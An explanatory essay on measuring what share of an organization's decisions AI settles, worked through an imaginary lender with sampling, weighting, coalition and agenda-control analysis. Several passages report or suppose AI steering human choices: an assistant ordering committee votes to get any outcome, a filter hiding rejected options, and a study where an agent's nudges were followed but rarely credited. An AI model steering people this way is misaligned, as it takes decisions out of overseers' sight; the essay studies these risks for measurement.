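Suppose 20 of the lender's employees have authority to decide something that might go unlogged. The analyst takes their names from the decision-rights register and adds anyone whose colleagues say they decide things in practice. All 20 take part, including the finance director, because volunteers may differ from the rest. Together they work 32,000 hours a year. Software draws 443 pairs of an employee and a working minute from the whole year, about 22 per person. *How do we use the time?*, a study of psychiatric nurses, warns that work sampling can miss tasks that staff do at set hours or leave until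 the end of a shift, so the draw has to include evenings and month-ends.

The lender's staff have to report on their own work, because an observer can see that a manager is reading but not that the manager is deciding whether to write off a debt. *Mapping nurses' activities in surgical hospital wards* repeats the usual advice to prefer trained observers, since self-reports can be biased, but makes an exception for mostly cognitive work.

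Each person gets a message without warning and answers five questions:

1. Were you working on a decision when the message arrived? If not, what did you last decide?
2. Who else was deciding, and how much time did it take in all?
3. What did AI contribute (nothing, information, a list of options, a recommendation)?
4. Could you have chosen otherwise, given your authority, your time and what you knew?
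5. Will any system record the decision?

The fourth question separates approval from a real choice, as the person sees it. The fifth lets the analyst exclude decisions already in the loan log. Answers about the last decision help find kinds of decisions that the register omits, but they are hard to turn into counts. A decision made just before a three-hour workshop remains the "last" one for three hours, so its chance of being named depends on how soon the next one happens.

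Suppose 400 of the 443 moments get an answer, and in 60 of them the person was working on a decision that no system would record. Such decisions then take 15% of working time, plus or minus 3.5 percentage points. That is 4,800 hours a year, plus or minus about 1,100.

### From hours to decisions

A random moment is more likely to land in a long decision than a short one. Mintzberg observed five chief executives for a week each. Their phone calls averaged 6 minutes and their scheduled meetings 68, so a random moment was 11 times as likely to fall in an average scheduled meeting as in an average call. Scheduled meetings filled 59% of their hours and calls only 6%, although there were more calls.

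To count decisions, the analyst weights each one by the inverse of its duration:

decisions represented = hours represented by one moment ÷ hours the decision took

Each answered moment represents 80 of the lender's working hours (32,000 ÷ 400). A moment spent on a 15-minute decision about a payment holiday therefore represents 320 such decisions, and one spent on a two-hour choice of supplier represents 40. In this table, a decision counts as settled by AI if AI recommended the outcome and the person reported having had no real chance to choose otherwise.

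| Kind of decision | Moments | Staff time each | Estimated decisions | Moments where AI settled it | Estimated AI decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment holidays | 10 | 15 minutes | 3,200 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Suppliers, hiring and budgets | 50 | 2 hours | 2,000 | 5 | 200 |
| Total | 60 | | 5,200 | 9 | 1,480 |

AI settled the outcome in 15% of the sampled moments (9 of 60) but in an estimated 28% of the decisions (1,480 of 5,200), because it was most involved in short decisions.

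A decision's staff time should include the time of everyone who was deciding. A 24-minute meeting of five people uses two hours of staff time, so the sample is five times as likely to catch it as a 24-minute decision by one person. The analyst should also weight each sampled decision by the inverse of its own staff time, instead of dividing total decision time by the sample's average duration. If half of the payment holiday decisions took one person 5 minutes and half took one person 25, the true average would be 15 minutes, but the average in the sample would be nearly 22. Dividing by 22 would undercount the decisions by almost a third.

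Counts of short decisions are imprecise. The estimate of 3,200 payment holiday decisions comes from only ten sampled moments and has a margin of about 2,000, so the study can't rule out either the original guess of 2,000 or the alternative of 5,000. A more precise method is to ask people how many of these decisions they finished in the past working hour. Each decision finishes once, however long it took, so the answers need no weights. They would cover about 40 payment holiday decisions and roughly halve the margin, as long as people remember the hour correctly.

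### Decisions with nobody present

The AI model that cuts overdraft limits makes 4,000 decisions a year and uses no staff time, so staff sampled at random moments will never be working on one. The same is true of the 8,000 loan applications decided without human input. Weighting can't fix this because it only adjusts decisions that were sampled. The 28% therefore describes only unlogged decisions that take up staff time, and it can't serve as the lender's AI share.

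The estimate could even fall as AI's role grows. If an AI agent took over every payment holiday decision, those decisions would vanish from the sample. Only the 2,000 slower decisions would remain, of which AI settled 200, so the estimate would drop from 28% to 10%.

### Diaries and memory

*Is confidence in decisions related to feedback?* (Hogarth, 2004) is the closest real study to the lender's. Hogarth texted business executives at random moments, four or five times a day, and each time they answered a short questionnaire about the decision closest in time to the message, however trivial. Of 36 executives who had volunteered or expressed an interest, 24 sent usable answers. The first group found two weeks difficult, so Hogarth asked the second group for only one week. Executives also switched their phones off for part of the day and answered about whatever they were deciding when they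 reconnected. This probably left out some decisions made in meetings.

Hogarth also compared answers given in the moment with answers from memory. One group of students responded to texts, and another summarized its decisions over the previous two weeks. The group relying on memory reported more confidence in its decisions and more feedback on them. Staff asked in an annual survey "how often do you make the final choice yourself?" would also be relying on memory, and could well overstate their role.

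Diaries can cover far more people. In *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, Bandiera, Prat and colleagues reconstructed a week of 1,114 chief executives' time through daily phone calls to them or their assistants. Only 17% of the firms they approached took part, though that is high for a survey of chief executives. The researchers recorded only activities longer than 15 minutes. That limit is sensible for studying how executives spend their time but poor for counting decisions, since the average call in Mintzberg's study was shorter.

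Mintzberg also objected that a diary's categories must be chosen in advance, so the researcher can learn only how often people do things the researcher already had in mind. A form that lists only "recommendation" and "nothing" would miss an AI-written briefing that left out the best option. Mintzberg instead watched five managers, for five weeks in total, and created the categories as he went. The lender could do this for a few days before writing its questionnaire.

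Ordinary employees don't answer every diary prompt either. They completed 63% of questionnaires in *A Diary Study on Anticipated Leisure Time, Morning Recovery*, and German teachers completed 70% in *Unveiling situation‐specific emotion regulation behaviour among teachers*. Neither rate would meet the Medicaid rule. People also misjudge how long their work takes. In *Comparing time and motion methods to study personnel time*, stockroom managers in Senegal reported working days that averaged 80 minutes longer than observers recorded. Such errors would distort the weights. If collections officers reported 20 minutes for calls that took 15, the estimate of 3,200 payment holidays would fall to 2,400.

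### Hiding and exaggerating AI use

People have most reason to give false answers to the third question, about what AI contributed. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) cites a survey in which 53% of employees did not tell their employers that they used generative AI. Some workers in the paper's own study regarded removing signs of AI from their output as a mark of expertise. Hiding even a few uses of AI distorts the estimate when each answer carries a large weight. If AI had also decided two of the six payment holidays that officers said they decided themselves, the lender's figure should have been 41%, not 28%.

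One way to look for hidden AI use is to ask people about their colleagues. In *Underreporting of AI use*, Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) asked 338 university students about their own use and their peers', and found a 30-point gap. But as KQED points out, the students could have understated their own use, overestimated everyone else's, or both. The lender would do better to compare a random subset of answers with its chatbot's logs, though the logs won't include use on personal phones.

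Being watched can also change what people do. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorize images with AI recommendations, and told them that an evaluator's feedback would help determine who was offered better-paid work. They switched to the AI's answer in 30.5% of cases when the evaluator could see only their accuracy, but in 26.2% when the evaluator could also see how often they switched. Their accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. A study could therefore lower the AI use it measures if managers see the answers.

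Where managers reward AI use, the error is instead toward overstating it. A Chinese medical-device company required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month, with fines for repeated failure. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that 31% of the queries were repeated or unrelated to work, a share that fell to 18% when the company lowered the target to 100. Under the 200-query target, 12% of the employees who used the assistant at all sent exactly 200. In a survey of 1,000 US employees by the software company Visier, reported in PCWPlus' *A dolgozók úgy tesznek, mintha használnák az AI-t, hogy lenyűgözzék a főnöküket* (2026), nearly half admitted exaggerating how much they used AI or how good they were at it. Before interpreting the answers, the analyst should find out whether employees are under pressure to overstate or understate their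 AI use. The analyst should also ask about one particular decision, because employees can more easily claim to use AI all the time than give an example.

### Whether this is surveillance

Employees could reasonably object that their employer is spying on them if it messages them at random times to ask what they are doing and whether AI did it. The company that Gong and colleagues studied shows why they might worry, because it stored the full text and time of every query and fined people over their totals.

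A sample can be much less intrusive than that. The lender's study interrupts each person about 22 times a year, while the median diary study in *A qualitative approach to guide choices for designing a diary study* interrupts people five times a day. An outside researcher can collect the answers, keep them out of appraisals, and give the lender only group totals. Almog's result suggests that this would improve the data as well as protect the staff. But the groups have to be large enough to hide individual answers. If only the finance director writes off debts, a row for write-offs reveals the director's answers.

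Keeping respondents anonymous makes their answers harder to check. One check that CMS accepts is tracing 5% to 10% of each quarter's responses to supporting records such as work schedules and leave approvals, which requires knowing who gave each response. The outside researcher could keep the names until the checks are finished and then delete them.

Another fear is that the lender will use the results to decide whose jobs to automate. Deleting names doesn't help with this, because a total for the collections team would still show that AI already settles many of its payment holidays. The lender could agree with staff in advance on what it may use the results for, but staff would have to trust it to keep that agreement.

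## Combining counts into a figure for a whole organization

The analyst now has three counts for the imaginary lender, from the loan log, the unregistered overdraft cuts and the work sampling. The work sampling counted AI recommendations that staff had no real chance to reject, so the loan count should also include approvals that clerks gave without a proper review. Under the two-minute rule, the loan count is then 3,400.

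| Source | Decisions | Settled by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Loan log | 10,000 | 3,400 |
| Overdraft cuts | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Unlogged decisions, from work sampling | 5,200 | 1,480 |
| Total | 19,200 | 8,880 |

The AI share for the whole lender is 46%, but it would be 32% without the overdraft cuts. A single account therefore has a large effect on the total, as the largest filer does in the EU database. The total also gives choosing a supplier or a budget the same weight as cutting someone's overdraft by $50.

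### Choosing weights

Even among loans, weighting decisions by money instead of counting them equally can change the result greatly. Suppose the 800 applications that people decide are for business loans averaging $500,000, while the other 9,200 average $5,000. People alone then decide 8% of the cases but 90% of the money requested ($400 million of $446 million).

The analyst could instead weight each decision by the number of people it affects, say one for a personal loan and ten for a business loan, since a company's staff may depend on it. Another option is to count only decisions that are hard to reverse. The lender can invite back an applicant it refused, but it can't easily recall money it has paid out. If it granted 3,000 loans, of which the model alone granted 2,000 and people alone 400, the shares are:

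| Weight | AI alone | People alone | Who could set the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case counts once | 25% | 8% | Nobody needs to |
| Money requested | 3% | 90% | Finance staff, from loan records |
| People affected | 15% | 47% | A regulator or consumer group |
| Hard to reverse | 67% | 13% | Complaints staff and an ombudsman |

The lender shouldn't decide alone which decisions count as reversible, because an applicant who lost a house because of a refusal would not call that refusal easy to reverse.

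A fourth weight is the number of later cases a decision governs, which matters most for changes to rules and models. The analyst can calculate this weight by replaying old cases. If AI agents had lowered the lender's debt limit, crediting them with the 400 refusals caused by the lower limit would raise the AI share after the change from 21.5% to 25.5%. The analyst would then have to subtract those refusals from the rule engine's count to avoid counting them twice.

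A lender that wants to look cautious could quote 3%, and a company selling credit models could quote 67%. Whoever sets the weights should therefore do so before seeing the results. Publishing the four shares in the table side by side is better than averaging them, which would give 27%, close to the plain count, and hide how much they differ.

Anthropic already publishes similar figures about its own research and development. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites those for August 2026, when Anthropic's model Claude "led" 26% of the work and AI at least collaborated on more than 90%. These are shares of work rather than decisions, but a reader who saw only the first figure would get a very different impression of AI's role from one who saw only the second.

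### When the mix of cases changes

As with Upstart's automation rate, a change in the mix of cases can move the AI share even if every process stays the same. In this example, the lender's model makes three times as many overdraft cuts in the second year because more customers are in financial trouble:

| | Loans decided by AI | Overdraft cuts decided by AI | Total AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 25% of 10,000 | 100% of 4,000 | 46% |
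| Second year, processes unchanged | 25% of 10,000 | 100% of 12,000 | 66% |
| Second year, less AI in both | 20% of 10,000 | 90% of 12,000 | 58% |
| Less AI in both, first-year mix | 20% of 10,000 | 90% of 4,000 | 40% |

In the third row, the lender has given work back to people in both processes, yet the total is still 12 points higher than in the first year. Statisticians call this conflict between totals and subgroups Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson’s Paradox* opens with an example in which the overall success rate is 50% with or without treatment, but the rate is higher with treatment among both men (61% against 57%) and women (44% against 40%).

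Holding the mix constant, as in the last row, correctly shows a fall from 46% to 40%. StatLit's *Standardization or Standardizing* does this for the death rates of two hospitals. Giving them the same mix of patients reverses their order, so the rural hospital has the higher rate.

The 58% is still correct, and customers did encounter AI decisions more often that year. The analyst should publish it along with the 40%, which shows whether the lender handed over more of its existing work. A fixed mix also leaves out any kind of decision that didn't exist in the first year, so new processes need to be reported separately.

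### Which groups can settle an outcome

Weights don't help much with a decision that several people and AI systems make together. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) instead use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. They ask which coalitions of people and AI systems are decisive, meaning their members can settle the outcome if they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any member would make it no longer decisive.

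Suppose a committee of five people decides the lender's largest business loans by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a loan, so there are ten minimal coalitions. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics, which are the distribution of decisive coalitions, the size of the minimal ones and their composition. For the committee, the last two would change like this:

| Committee | Size of minimal coalitions | People only | Mixed | AI only |
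|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five people | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Three people, two AI systems | 3 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Two people, three AI systems | 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Cutting the committee to three people is an example of human disenfranchisement, the first of the report's three pathways by which people lose agency. Giving seats to AI systems is the second, AI enfranchisement. Going from two AI seats to three raises AI's share of the votes from 40% to 60%, so the AI systems can then settle any decision without a person's vote and block any decision the people want.

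In the model's formal end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for all choices. At the lender, this might mean that the credit model alone could settle every loan, overdraft and budget. A founder who decides everything would also fit, so the end state describes how concentrated power is. The analyst needs the composition metric to see whether AI holds that power.

These metrics describe who could settle an outcome, which may differ from who did. The first row of the table would look the same if all five people on the committee voted for whatever the credit model recommended. The approach therefore complements tests of whether people really review recommendations, but can't replace them.

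### When AI controls which options reach people

The third pathway is AI agenda control, in which AI shapes the alternatives that people choose from. Suppose 300 companies apply to the lender for large loans, and an AI model rejects 240 of the requests and passes the other 60 to the committee. The measured AI share is zero if the lender logs only the committee's votes, but 80% (240 of 300) if it also logs the model's rejections.

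The order of the votes can matter as much as the list of options. Suppose the five members rank the possible outcomes for one applicant like this:

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Full loan | Smaller loan | Refusal |
| Two | Smaller loan | Refusal | Full loan |
| One | Refusal | Full loan | Smaller loan |

The last member thinks a half-funded project would be the worst result. Majorities prefer the full loan to the smaller one, the smaller loan to refusal, and refusal to the full loan. Suppose an AI assistant prepares the agenda. If it puts the smaller loan against refusal first, the smaller loan wins, then loses to the full loan. If it starts with the two loans, the full loan wins, then loses to refusal. By choosing the order, the assistant can get any of the three outcomes without having a vote of its own, as long as members back the option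 they prefer in each vote.

*Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) shows that an agenda setter who doesn't vote can have dictatorial power even when voters look ahead. The model assumes that everyone knows everyone's preferences. The result also depends on majority preferences that the setter can exploit, so it wouldn't carry over to a committee that broadly agrees.

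Measuring this pathway takes information that decision logs usually lack:

- the voting rule, and who can change it or the membership
- how each member voted
- which options the AI left out
- the order in which members considered the rest

The lender's decision-rights register may contain the voting rule, and an agent trace may list the rejected options. The lender could also test the filter by adding a random 24 of the 240 rejected requests to the committee's papers. If the committee granted six of them, the filter would be blocking roughly 60 loans a year that the committee would have granted.

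AI can also steer a choice without removing any options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 analysts use an AI coding agent to study data and recommend a policy. For each of four choices about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it had no influence. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments but only 15% mentioned the agent. A log would attribute all these decisions to the analysts, and asking the analysts might not have corrected the record.

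One of the four choices was whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight, according to 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report. An analyst who wants an AI agent's help combining the lender's counts faces much the same choice, and would be wise to settle the weights before asking.

### Does a high share mean lost influence?

The forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* objects that many proposed measures don't distinguish uses of AI that empower people from those that disempower them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they might just be getting more done. Anthropic finds that people using its coding agent decide what to build, while the agent decides how to build it. An analyst who counted every technical choice as a decision would get a very high AI share for a project that its owner fully directs.

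The analysts who followed the agent so closely may still have benefited. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with AI and 55% of those done without, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the comparison group was only 11 analysts, who had chosen to work without AI. Still, following the agent may have been as sensible as approving a reliable model's recommendations without reading them.

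The objection is right that the share alone measures only delegation. But analysts can also measure whether people can still challenge decisions and revise the arrangements for making them, which *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats as part of meaningful agency. *Who's in Charge?* assessed disempowerment separately from use, and Anthropic estimates that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 of the 1.5 million conversations studied had the potential for severe disempowerment. The study also found that disempowerment potential was becoming more common in user feedback data, though the reasons are unclear.

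Other measures could accompany an organization's AI share. One is the share's trend, with the mix of cases held constant. Another is reversibility, which Moon and Boudreaux recommend assessing by asking whether the organization could restore human decision-making. The lender's model decides about ten applications per working day by itself. The lender could switch it off for one day each year and count how many of those ten its staff can handle. If they managed eight in the first year and three in the third, the delegation would have become much harder to undo, even if the AI share were still 25%.

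The third measure is whether people can refuse. The analyst can check whether an applicant can insist on a human decision, whether a clerk can reject a recommendation without being penalized, and whether the lender can turn down its supplier's next model. The analyst can also count how often people use these rights, though a right that nobody uses may be either unnecessary or impractical.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also recommend using several metrics together, because each has weaknesses that others can offset. They note, for example, that a rise in AI's use for high-stakes decisions would be more worrying if defects in AI-generated work were also rising.

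### What happens when the share becomes a target

Suppose the lender's board orders managers to cut the share of loans decided by AI alone from 25% to 15%. The managers could meet this target by sending 1,000 of the model's 2,500 yearly decisions to a clerk who clicks "approve" on each. At six seconds per click, this would take 100 minutes a year and could leave every outcome unchanged.

Counting unread approvals as AI decisions would close that loophole, but if clerks knew that an approval counts as human once the file has been open for two minutes, they could leave files open while doing something else. The managers could also replace the model with a long table of its past outputs. The table would be a set of fixed rules, so the AI share would fall while the automation rate stayed at 80%.

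Public policy may add to the pressure. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a human in the loop is becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States. Moon and Boudreaux suggest that policymakers consider minimum levels of human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes fields. Such a minimum is harder to meet with a token clerk, because the person must be able to block the outcome, but an organization could still appoint someone who never does.

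Bodkin and colleagues propose a test that is harder to fake. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. Each month, the lender's auditors might similarly pick 20 loans after they were approved and ask the clerks to explain the approvals without AI. The lender would have to let clerks reread the files first, since few people remember one loan among hundreds. Some clerks would then work out a reason they didn't have when they approved the loan.
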